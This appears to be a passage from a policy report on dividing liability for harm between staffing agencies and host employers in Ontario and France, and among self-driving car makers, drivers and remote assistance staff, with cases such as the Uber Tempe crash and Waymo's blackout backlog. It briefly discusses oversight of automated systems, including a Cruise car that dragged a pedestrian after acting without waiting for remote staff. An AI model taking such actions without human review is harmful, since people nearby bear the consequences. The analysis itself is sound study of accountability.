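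These findings fit the idea that hosts have too little reason to take injured workers back. They may also reflect that a host has no duty to keep an agency worker's place open, or that the assignment might have ended soon anyway. Broten and colleagues did not compare hosts that paid for injuries with hosts that did not, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

Workers' compensation, including settlements, made up for the extra lost income on average, though some of that money may have been for medical care. So when an agency worker returned to work late, the agency's insurer probably paid much of the cost and could then raise the agency's premium.

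### Tenure, age, job type and reporting

The strongest alternative explanation for the higher claim rates is that agency workers tend to be newer to their jobs. Among Ohio workers with serious injuries and a known hiring date, the median agency worker had been in the job for 55 days and the median permanent worker for 695. Breslin and Smith (2006), whom Foley cites, found that Canadian workers in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to file a lost-workday claim as those with more than a year's experience.

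An effect that large could account for most of the gap. Suppose people in their first month work 40 percent of agency workers' hours but 5 percent of permanent workers' hours, and have four times everyone else's injury risk per hour. Agency workers would then have 1.9 times the injury rate of permanent workers, even if hosts treated both groups identically. The Washington and Ohio rates are not adjusted for tenure. Foley's interview comparisons are, but they cover working conditions rather than injury rates.

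Age probably matters less. In a 2005 national survey, 19.3 percent of agency workers were under 25, compared with 9.7 percent of full-time permanent workers. Even if people under 25 were twice as likely to be injured as everyone else, that difference would make agency workers' injury rate only about 9 percent higher than permanent workers'.

The mix of industries does not explain Washington's gap either, since adjusting for it increased the ratio from 1.44 to 2.01. But the job groups are broad, and the same group may include both a machine shop's press operator and the person who sweeps its floor.

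Differences in reporting could distort the ratio in either direction. *Workers' Compensation Claims by Temporary Help Services Workers and Traditional Employees* (2017), a paper released by the US Department of Labor, describes the theory that agency workers may file more false claims because their agency knows less about the worksite. If so, the excess should be greatest for injuries that are hard to disprove, such as back strain. But Foley found a smaller gap for strains and similar conditions than for other injuries.

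Agency workers also have reasons not to report injuries. Many hope that the host will hire them permanently, and reporting an injury could cost them the assignment. If they report a smaller share of their injuries than permanent workers do, the true gap is larger than the gap in claims. Al-Tarawneh and colleagues cite one study that found more under-reporting among agency workers and two that found no difference.

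### Separating insurance from agency work

None of these comparisons varies who pays for an agency worker's injury. Someone who moves from a permanent job to an agency job comes under different insurance arrangements, but usually also has less experience at the site, less job security and two firms to answer to. The claim rates cannot show how much each change contributes to the difference between the two groups.

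The insurance arrangement is also broadly the same in Washington's warehouses and on its farms. Yet agency workers had a lower claim rate than permanent workers in warehouses and more than five times the permanent workers' rate on farms. Who pays therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it could still raise injury rates in both places.

A better test would compare similar agency workers at hosts that pay for injuries and hosts that don't, or follow the same hosts before and after a change in who pays. Reforms in France and Ontario that were meant to make hosts pay come closer to this than any of the four American datasets.

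## Interviews and reforms in the staffing industry

Ontario divides the cost of an agency worker's injury much as US states do. Under its *Workplace Safety and Insurance Act, 1997*, an agency that lends a worker to a host business remains the employer, so it pays the premiums and the injury goes on its record. In 2014 the province passed a law that would let it charge hosts for these injuries instead, partly because of interviews in which agencies and hosts described how they divided up dangerous work. Agencies in Ontario still pay the premiums, but France has begun charging many hosts half the cost of agency workers' injuries.

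### Sending risky work to agencies

MacEachen, Lippel and colleagues (2012), in *Workers’ compensation experience-rating rules and the danger to workers’ safety*, asked why agencies would accept the cost of injuries at worksites they do not control. They held interviews and focus groups with 64 people:

- 19 agency workers, mostly in low-wage jobs such as warehouse work
- 22 staff from 17 agencies, from multinationals to firms with a single office
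- 12 staff from 11 host employers, including site supervisors
- 11 experts, including regulators, a safety inspector and a workers' advocate

Hosts and agencies spoke openly about moving dangerous work to agency workers. One site manager hired them for half a day at a time to unload heavy containers because he did not want his own staff to do it. A risk specialist at a multinational agency said clients used agency workers for jobs they did not want to do themselves. The safety inspector described a firm that opened a shipping container, saw that the plywood inside was badly stacked, and called an agency for two workers. The load fell and killed one of them.

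The insurance rules rewarded this in two ways. An agency worker's injury did not affect the host's record, and the agency often paid a lower basic premium for the same work. In 2011, agencies paid C$4.83 per C$100 of wages for all non-clerical workers, while makers of wooden boxes and pallets paid C$6.83 and roofers paid C$14.16, according to the study's final report, *Understanding the Management of Injury Prevention and Return to Work* (MacEachen, Saunders and colleagues, 2014). On C$100,000 of wages, using an agency would have cut the premium by C$2,000 for pallet work and C$9,330 for roofing.

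The rules also left some hosts unaware of injuries on their own sites. One site manager noticed that agency workers kept not coming back, and learned only by asking around that one had hurt his back. If such injuries had raised the host's premium, the host would have had a reason to investigate them. Government inspectors were no more likely to notice, because high claim rates triggered their visits and these claims were on the agency's record. One agency owner recalled a host receiving a safety award on a day when two of the agency's workers left its site by ambulance.

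*A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety* (Menger‐Ogle, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts from 15 staffing companies in the United States. Representatives of all 15 said that hosts treated agency workers differently from their own staff, for example by giving them more dangerous jobs or less training. Nine described hosts that broke safety promises or concealed hazards, and ten said that hosts changed workers' jobs without telling the agency. Six thought these changes happened because the office that signed the contract had not told supervisors its terms, which is a failure of communication more than of incentives.

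### Why agencies could not make worksites safe

Many of the Ontario agencies inspected a site before sending anyone there, but conditions could change after the inspector left. The owner of a small agency said that one customer removed the guards from a machine whenever agency staff were away, because it ran faster without them. The agency's only three injuries in two years had happened there.

Agency staff could also miss hazards that were in plain view. The government inspector investigated a death at a site that an agency had already surveyed. The survey included a question about machine guards, but the guards fell far short of the legal requirements.

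After the first visit, agencies relied on workers to report problems. A recruiter said that a host might respond to a complaint by asking for a different worker, so workers had good reason to keep quiet. Agencies could withdraw workers from a dangerous site, but they hesitated. One owner asked a construction firm two or three times to put a rail around an opening three or four stories up before pulling a worker off the job.

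### Why agencies rarely charged hosts

Ontario's insurance board could already transfer all or part of an injury's cost from a staffing agency to a host employer whose negligence had caused it. In the interviews, only smaller agencies had used this option, and only when the cost threatened their survival. One had sent a young man to move boxes, but a manager at the host put him on a machine that crushed one of his limbs. The agency spent heavily on legal and management help, eventually got the cost transferred, and lost the client, as it had expected.

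Recruiters at another agency feared that a client facing such a claim would leave without paying C$25,000 in outstanding bills. Two managers at a host company confirmed that they would call another agency. An appeals tribunal had also refused to transfer the whole cost to a negligent host because the agency had not made the worker's duties clear.

This is a problem for the argument that firms can fix a poor division of losses by contract. A regulator said that agencies included likely injury costs in their prices, so hosts did pay something for the risk. But a price agreed in advance rewards a host for safety only if the agency can tell safe hosts from dangerous ones and charge the safe ones less, and these agencies often could not.

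Some small agencies escaped the cost altogether by closing. Company directors in Ontario are accountable for money owed to the insurance board, but the board cannot collect if the business has shut down and its directors have no identifiable assets. Since an agency needs little more than a phone, it can become judgment-proof at almost no cost. The inspector returned to one agency after a worker's death and found that it had shortened its name to its initials, changed its director and moved down the hall.

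### What the interviews can establish

MacEachen and colleagues chose people for what they were likely to know rather than at random (purposive sampling). They recruited workers through online advertisements and referrals, some from groups that support injured workers. Of the 19 workers, 11 had been injured in an agency job. The sample is well suited to learning how hosts shift risk, but it cannot show how many hosts do so or how many injuries result.

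Some host managers admitted giving agency workers the heaviest work, or threatening to drop an agency that tried to pass on costs. These admissions deserve more weight than the other testimony because the managers had little to gain from making them. Agencies and the American staffing companies pay for injuries, so they have a reason to blame hosts. The American interviewees were also found through an industry safety committee and a safety training program, so they may have paid more attention to hazards than most.

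The accounts of dangerous work seem to conflict with Foley's interviews in Washington State, where injured agency workers reported no more exposure to most hazards than permanent workers did. Both could be accurate if hosts outsource a few very dangerous tasks while most agency jobs are ordinary. Foley and MacEachen and colleagues also studied different questions, since only Foley compared agency workers with permanent ones.

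The interviews give weaker support to the 2012 paper's broader claim that experience rating encouraged the growth of staffing agencies. The paper acknowledges that agencies also flourish in the United Kingdom, Sweden and Spain, which do not use experience rating for workplace safety. Insurance also does not explain all of the mistreatment. At one Ontario site, permanent workers saw agency workers as a threat to their jobs, so they hid materials from them and did not show them how to lift safely.

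### Ontario's unused power to charge hosts

In November 2014, the Ontario legislature responded with an amendment that let the government make a regulation requiring the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB) to put an agency worker's injury on the host's record and adjust the host's premium. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Ontario intends to make client employers liable for injury-related cost* (2015), the interviews helped bring the problem to light, and the labour minister cited the institute's input. The government did not make the regulation at first because the board was reviewing its experience rating system.

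The death of Amina Diaby, a 23-year-old agency worker, exposed the gap in September 2016. She had been at the Toronto bakery Fiera Foods for two weeks when her headscarf caught in an unguarded machine and strangled her. Mojtehedzadeh (2018) reported in the Toronto Star article *New law to make employers accountable for temp worker injuries* that the board then mailed Fiera a C$44,000 premium rebate for its apparently good safety record. Board officials looked for ways to treat Fiera as the responsible employer and eventually used special powers to revoke the rebate. Fiera also pleaded guilty to a safety offense and was fined C$300,000.

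The government brought the amendment into force on April 6, 2018. The law firm Mathews Dinsdale noted in *Ontario Takes Next Step Toward Making WSIB Claim Reporting and Claim Costs* (2018) that regulations were still needed to set when and how hosts would pay, and that self-insured employers would be exempt. A different party won the June election before any regulation appeared. The law firm Siskinds later advised employers that agencies remained responsible for the costs.

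In September 2019 Enrico Miranda became the fifth agency worker to die at Fiera or an affiliated company. An open letter published by the Ontario Federation of Labour urged the premier to put the amendment into effect. HuffPost reported at the time that agencies were still paying for the claims. The power appears to remain unused. As of April 2026, the Act still treated the agency as the employer and required a regulation before the host could be charged.

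### Matching agencies' premiums to their clients' industries

The board made a smaller change on its own. Since January 2020, its policy *Temporary Employment Agencies* has classified agencies by their clients' industries, with a separate premium rate for each class. An agency that supplies workers to a pallet maker now belongs to the pallet maker's class, which largely removes the discount that agencies had in 2011.

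The 2020 policy gives a host less reason to outsource dangerous work. But it does not put injuries on the host's record, and an agency may still spread the cost of injuries at one careless host across all the hosts it supplies, so a host has little more reason to make the work safe.

It also overcharged some agencies for safe work, because a bookkeeper placed at a mining company fell into the mining class. After a 2022 review, described in *Temporary Employment Agencies rate setting modifications*, the board decided to move office workers into the existing low-risk class for professional, scientific and technical businesses. The 2023 rate for that class was C$0.21 per C$100 of wages. Workers' representatives objected that agencies could report manual workers as clerical and that the board lacked the means to catch them. Several agencies also asked for audits to prevent misuse.

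The exception took effect in January 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 292/24* (2024), and it also covers professional, technical and financial work. Under its current policy, the board still classifies agencies by their clients' industries for all other labor.

### Whether experience rating prevents injuries or only claims

Making hosts pay will protect workers only if higher premiums lead employers to prevent injuries. But premiums depend on claims, so an employer can also save money by disputing claims, hurrying injured workers back to work or discouraging them from reporting injuries. Suppose a claim would add C$20,000 to a firm's premiums. The firm could spend C$15,000 on a machine guard that prevents the injury, or C$1,000 persuading the worker not to report it. If it expects to suppress the claim without being caught, experience rating alone gives it no reason to buy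 the guard.

In the Ontario interviews, a recruiter at a multinational agency said that anyone reporting an injury had to fill in a 15-page form, which led some people to drop the matter. At another multinational, injured workers signed a statement that light duties would be available at 8 a.m. the next day, before anyone knew how badly they were hurt. The agency offered those duties even when a doctor advised rest, and many workers could not afford to refuse. A regulator said that some agencies contested every claim.

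Fiera had more than 400 workers, about 70 percent of them temporary, but reported only one injury involving lost work time in 2016. A WSIB official wrote in an internal email that the company's figures suggested "a history of not reporting minor accidents." The figures are hard to interpret because injuries to agency workers would normally appear on the agencies' records.

The IWC Community Legal Clinic, which advocates for injured workers, argued in its *IWC submission on Temporary Employment Agency rate setting* (2022) that experience rating does not improve safety and encourages employers to suppress claims. The interviews support the point about suppression but cannot test whether experience rating improves safety. Employers may respond to higher premiums by preventing some injuries and hiding others, so a fall in claims alone would not show how many injuries were prevented.

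A better test would follow injuries that are hard to hide, such as deaths and amputations, or use hospital records that do not depend on a claim. If claims fell after an employer became subject to experience rating but hospital admissions for work injuries did not, the employer was probably managing claims. If both fell, it was probably preventing injuries.

Experience rating may also work differently for hosts than for agencies. A host can replace a machine guard in its own factory, but an agency cannot, so managing claims is often the agency's cheapest response. Moving the cost to the host would therefore make prevention more likely, but it would also give the host a reason to hide injuries, which its supervisors are usually the first to know about. Charging a firm for its AI agents' failures would create a similar temptation if the firm also kept the only logs.

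### France's equal division of injury costs

France has gone further than Ontario. Its labor code makes the host responsible for safety during an agency worker's assignment, but the agency used to bear most of the cost of injuries. In *Coûts des arrêts de travail pour les entreprises de travail temporaire*, the legislator Pacquot (2024) called this unfair and asked the government to consider moving the cost to hosts. His question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2024. A decree issued on July 5 divided the cost equally between agencies and hosts.

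The French construction industry's safety body, OPPBTP, explains the change in *Article R242-6-1 du Code de la sécurité sociale*. The host's share used to depend on the severity of the injury but no longer does.

| Lasting effect of the injury | Host's share before | Host's share now |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent disability rated at 10 percent or more | One third | Half |
| Less severe permanent disability, or none | Nothing | Half |

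The shares apply to the average cost of injuries in the same category, not to the actual bill. A host that hurries a worker back a few days early therefore saves nothing unless the shorter absence moves the injury into a cheaper category. If the host enters insolvency proceedings, the whole cost returns to the agency, so the agency still has a reason to check its clients' finances.

The decree is close to the weak form of the proposal. As in the earlier model of an equal division, both parties have a reason to take care, because the agency can still save money by screening and training its workers.

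Hosts will feel the change gradually, because each year's premium rate depends on injuries from three earlier years.

| Year of premium rate | Injuries divided under the old rule | Injuries divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2022 and 2023 | 2024 |
| 2027 | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
| 2028 | None | 2024, 2025 and 2026 |

Suppose a large host has one agency worker injured each year, with no permanent disability and an average cost of €6,000. None of that cost affected its premium under the old rule, but the new one counts €3,000 toward its 2026 rate, €6,000 toward its 2027 rate and €9,000 toward its 2028 rate.

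The size of the host also matters. Firms with at least 150 employees pay a rate based on their own record, those with 20 to 149 pay a mixture of their own rate and their industry's, and those with fewer than 20 pay only the industry's collective rate. Half the cost of an injury at a small workshop now goes into that collective rate, but the workshop shares the increase with every other small firm in its category, so its premium would hardly change if it made its machines safer.

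### How to tell whether the French reform works

To measure the decree's effect, researchers could compare how agency workers' injuries per hour changed after the decree at hosts with 150 or more employees and at hosts with fewer than 20. If the decree encourages prevention, the rate should fall more at the larger hosts. Researchers could also compare agency workers with each host's permanent employees, because the decree did not change who pays for the permanent employees' injuries.

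This would require records that link each injured agency worker to the host, along with the hours agency workers spent there. Without the hours, a host that hired fewer agency workers would appear to have become safer. Researchers would also need to know whether hosts had moved dangerous tasks to subcontractors, and how long each worker had been at the site, since newcomers get hurt more often.

Hosts could have learned of the decree in July 2024, but it first affected their premiums in 2026. A fall in injuries before 2026 would suggest that hosts had planned ahead, and a later fall would suggest that they responded only when their bills changed. The new division also covers injuries from the first half of 2024, which the decree could not have prevented because they happened before it.

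Claim suppression will be especially hard to rule out because the host's share rose most, from nothing to half, for injuries with little or no lasting effect, which are the easiest to hide. Deaths and amputations would give more reliable evidence, but the most serious injuries are rare, and the host's share for them rose only from a third to half. Hospital records of less serious injuries, such as broken bones, may therefore be the best way to distinguish prevented injuries from concealed ones.

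## Crashes, stoppages and remote staff of self-driving cars

In the staffing industry, a host employer that can stop dangerous work often pays little for the injuries that result. Self-driving cars offer two other arrangements. In a supervised car, the person behind the wheel must watch the road and can brake, while the manufacturer controls the software and the warnings. In a driverless fleet, one company usually monitors the cars, stops them and pays for crashes. The fleet is closer to the strong form of the proposal, but the company may still pay little when its cars block a road.

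### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

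The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to then delay braking for one second, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent maneuvers. The car did not alert Vasquez when the delay began.

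Uber was relying on her to brake. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down toward it for about five seconds when she looked up, one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that after leaving a curve, an attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds to brake and still stop in time.

Vasquez had the access and authority to stop the car, and she would have had the information if she had been watching the road. Uber's own decisions had made it more likely that nobody would be:

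- In the fall of 2017 it cut the staff in each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars.
- It switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.
- It had a camera pointed at each driver but seldom checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, and it fired nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez.

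The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Visual Expert, a site about human perception in accidents, objects that the official cause still focuses on Vasquez and leaves out what the company did. The NTSB does not decide who is legally liable, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits.

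Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, who was in the car, with negligent homicide. She faced prison, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

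### Whether blaming the driver made testing safer

Uber made its main safety improvements before Vasquez was charged. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, begun monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and reprogrammed its software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. It left the factory-installed emergency braking on and limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

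Several pressures on Uber could explain these changes. Arizona's governor had suspended the company's permission to test eight days after the crash, the NTSB was investigating, and the death had damaged the company's reputation. Because these pressures coincided, the case cannot show how much the settlement mattered. The company did have cheap precautions available that Vasquez did not. Volvo, which built the car, ran simulations suggesting that its standard braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

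Vasquez looked away from the road even though she could lose her job for using a phone and Arizona law already forbade drivers to watch video. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine they rarely have to correct. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her lapse fits the laboratory experiments in which bonuses did little to help people catch an AI system's mistakes.

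Weak enforcement may also have played a part. If a driver expects to lose $20,000 by being fired, but thinks the chance of being caught in any month is 1 percent, breaking the ban has an expected cost of only $200 a month. Frequent checks of the video would have raised that figure without a harsher punishment, and only Uber could order them.

### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

In the next case, the driver was a customer rather than an employee. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and adjusts speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

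In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (2026) reports. Compensation for the whole crash came to about $129 million. Tesla's share was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek (2026). Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they can exceed the harm. Tesla's total bill was $243 million, nearly twice the compensation for the whole crash.

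McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted, and he settled separately with the victims (Fortune, 2025). Tesla maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that even the name Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead drivers about what the car could do.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek reported. That limit would cut what Tesla owes to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

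Punitive damages could change which safety features are worth a manufacturer's money. Suppose a better system for checking drivers' attention would cost Tesla $100 million and prevent one crash like this. Tesla would lose money on the system if it expected to pay $43 million for the crash, but save money if it expected to pay $243 million. A manufacturer could also overspend on safety if juries often awarded damages that exceeded the harm.

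There is little evidence so far that the verdict has changed Tesla's designs. The company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, so it seems to have expected a much better result. It had already recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation, to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers. Any later improvement could therefore be a response to regulators rather than the jury. Manufacturers can also respond to liability by trying to change the law. A Florida bill to limit their liability for driver-assistance systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

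There is even less sign that making drivers pay keeps them attentive. Drivers of supervised cars already risk dying in a crash, yet McGee still reached for his phone. Some crashes also depend on what the driver does to the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home. The jury's division of fault in *Benavides* gives both parties a reason to take care, as in the earlier models of bilateral care.

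### What seven companies disclosed about remote staff

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to blame or rely on, but remote assistance staff still help it. They might identify an object in the road as an empty bag when the car cannot, or approve a route around a construction site. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use these workers. All seven refused to say how often the workers intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

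Markey also asked about latency, the time information takes to travel between a car and its remote staff. The table gives one-way figures in milliseconds. A dash means that Markey's report gives no figure, not necessarily that the company refused to provide one.

| Company | Average latency | Worst-case latency | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld | In the US, with US licenses |
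| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | In the US, with US licenses |
| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 from staff to car | – | In the US; a few cannot get a license because of a disability |
| Nuro | 200 | – | In the US, with US licenses |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld | In the US, with US licenses; may drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | – | Half overseas, with local licenses |
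| Zoox | – | 333 | In the US, with US licenses |

Markey considers Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines an unnecessary risk, partly because of the longer delay. A car moving at 25 mph travels about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, compared with 5.5 feet in 150 milliseconds. The difference could matter a lot to someone steering the car remotely, and Markey cites research suggesting that remote driving becomes dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. But no research has found a dangerous threshold for remote assistance, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a car that has already stopped to wait for advice.

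The time a person needs to understand the scene is probably a bigger problem. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, makes this point in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025). He suggests that a driver called into a chaotic situation might need 45 seconds or a minute to react properly. He adds that a remote driver could find it harder still, because they cannot feel the car move and may have poor video at night.

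The seven refusals to disclose how often cars need remote help matter more than the differences in latency. A small staff could serve a large fleet if each car needed help once a month, but would be overwhelmed if each needed it every few minutes. Without that number, neither regulators nor victims can judge whether a company employs enough people. The companies may have commercial reasons for keeping it private, since competitors and investors could use it to judge how well their software works.

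### Advice or control

Waymo runs the largest fleet of the seven and has disclosed more about its staffing than Markey's report covers. It says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when its software cannot resolve a situation, and the software can use or reject the worker's reply. A US-based team deals with collisions and emergency responders.

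On this account, remote staff have only part of a driver's ability to halt the car. A worker who is not watching a car cannot notice that it is about to make a mistake, so the software must first detect its own uncertainty and request help. If it misinterprets a scene with high confidence, it sends no request.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that staff who only advise still have a role in safety. For example, they may decide what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape is a person, or whether a car can safely move after hitting someone. He argues that the test should be whether a worker's decision can hurt people, rather than whether the worker steers the car.

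In two cases, Waymo cars followed dangerous advice from remote staff, although the companies have assured Markey that their cars would ignore it. In San Francisco in January 2024, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the intersection. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury. In a more recent case, which Markey cites, the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from remote staff and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

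Koopman warns that describing what remote staff do as "advice" could leave nobody accountable. If the law treats the computer as the driver, a remote worker who causes a death may have broken no traffic law, and the computer cannot go to prison. Companies would then be free to hire cheap, poorly trained staff abroad. This danger is more serious for criminal and traffic law than for compensation, because a victim could still sue the company that built or ran the car.

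The form of that lawsuit depends on the state, as Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in an interview with Yoshida in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*. Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its driver, so a victim can sue that person, and usually the employer too, for ordinary negligence. Texas treats the automated system as the operator, which pushes victims toward claims that the product was defective. Koopman considers such claims too expensive for most victims, because they have to show what was wrong with the software.

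He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever its computer drives less carefully than the law requires of a person, including when it follows bad advice. He would apply this rule even if the remote staff work for a contractor. Otherwise a company could recreate the split inside its own fleet by outsourcing its monitoring to a firm with few assets. He prefers this rule to mainly blaming remote workers, who may have little time and a poor view, and whom a company could sacrifice to protect itself.

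### When a stopped car does harm

Uber's software delayed braking because an unnecessary emergency stop can be dangerous. Driverless fleets face the opposite problem, because a car that stops whenever it is uncertain can block a road.

On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the surge in requests caused a backlog. Cars sat in traffic waiting for replies, and the company suspended its service that evening.

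A fleet with enough remote staff for a normal day can have far too few in a blackout. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars send a request at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, and it may need help again at the next intersection. Koopman recommends that companies be able to bring in extra staff quickly during outages and earthquakes, when stranded cars are most likely to delay emergency crews.

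Other stoppages involve a single car. In May 2026 a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Yoshida describes a Tesla robotaxi that got stuck in a construction zone in Austin. After the passenger called for help, the car took about four minutes to get out, while heavy machinery operators moved aside.

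Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a car belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman notes that it had alerted its remote center to the crash but did not wait for a reply. Cruise controlled the car, employed the remote staff and faced the losses, but no one had the chance to intervene. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and its parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

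The company running a fleet bears more of the losses from crashes than from stoppages. A person hit by a car can sue, and video will usually show what happened. Someone whose ambulance arrives five minutes late has a much harder case, because they would have to prove that the delay made their injury worse. Hundreds of drivers stuck behind a stalled car each lose too little to sue. The company loses some fares when a car stops, but outsiders bear most of the harm. It therefore has a reason to stop its cars too readily, like the overseer in the earlier model that pays for failures but not for interruptions. It also has a reason to hire too few people to get the cars moving again.

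### California's fines for blocking emergency crews

California has tried in several steps to make companies responsible for stoppages. A 2024 law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), requires them to give emergency responders access within 30 seconds to a remote worker who can immobilize or move the car. The law also lets police cite a manufacturer when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, according to Asperin's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026). But companies still did not have to send anyone to the scene. Conklin (2026), who lobbies for California's cities, argues in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this could leave local emergency crews to clear the road.

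Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026. It takes effect in July 2028. The main duties, as CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) describes them, are:

- Companies must dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask for one. The state's motor vehicle department will set reasonable arrival times.
- They must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once.
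- If a failure affects the whole fleet, they must tell local authorities where the cars are and send technicians to any that they cannot recover remotely.
- For commercial cars without manual controls, remote staff must be able to turn the car off, move it as officials direct, or put it in neutral so that officials can push it.
- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California.

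A company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks an ambulance, fire truck or police car for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000. Cities and counties can sue to enforce the law, and they keep the penalties.

These fines make companies bear more of the losses from harm for which victims could rarely recover damages in court. Because the fines apply per vehicle, a blackout in which 100 cars each blocked emergency crews for too long could cost a company $1 million, which gives companies a reason to prepare for surges. The incentive is weaker on ordinary days. If a company expected to pay ten maximum fines a year, hiring more technicians would save it at most $100,000 in fines a year.

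The 30-minute limit also fits the harm poorly. A five-minute delay could kill someone in cardiac arrest but would not trigger the $10,000 fine. Once a car has blocked the road for 31 minutes, the company owes nothing more under that provision for leaving it there another hour. A fine that rose with each minute would match the harm more closely, but it would require reliable records of when officials called and when the car moved.

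Legislators weakened the bill's staffing rules before it passed. According to the Office of Senator Cortese, an earlier version would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold California licenses. The enacted rule names only remote drivers, so it does not appear to cover Waymo's staff in the Philippines if they only give advice. Whether a worker needs an American license therefore now depends on the distinction Koopman criticizes, between driving remotely and giving advice.

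The bill's sponsor had also wanted to stop one person from monitoring dozens of cars, and to guarantee responders a company contact on site within 10 minutes, according to *No Driver, No Oversight?* from the Office of Senator Cortese. The summary of the enacted law includes neither measure. The mid-2026 version of the bill would have made companies report each month how many incidents required remote staff to take control, according to an analysis by the Assembly Transportation Committee. The final summary instead lists quarterly data on technicians' response times and on stoppages and emergencies, so the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey may stay private.

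The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a labor union sponsored the bill and self-driving car companies opposed it. Both had money at stake, since the bill would have required companies to employ more people. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued that the state should set performance goals instead of prescribing how companies meet them. The fine for blocking responders comes close to such a goal, because a company can avoid it with better software, more remote staff or faster technicians. A fixed staffing ratio would have required the same number of staff per car even if a company's cars needed less help.

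### Texas and the federal regulator

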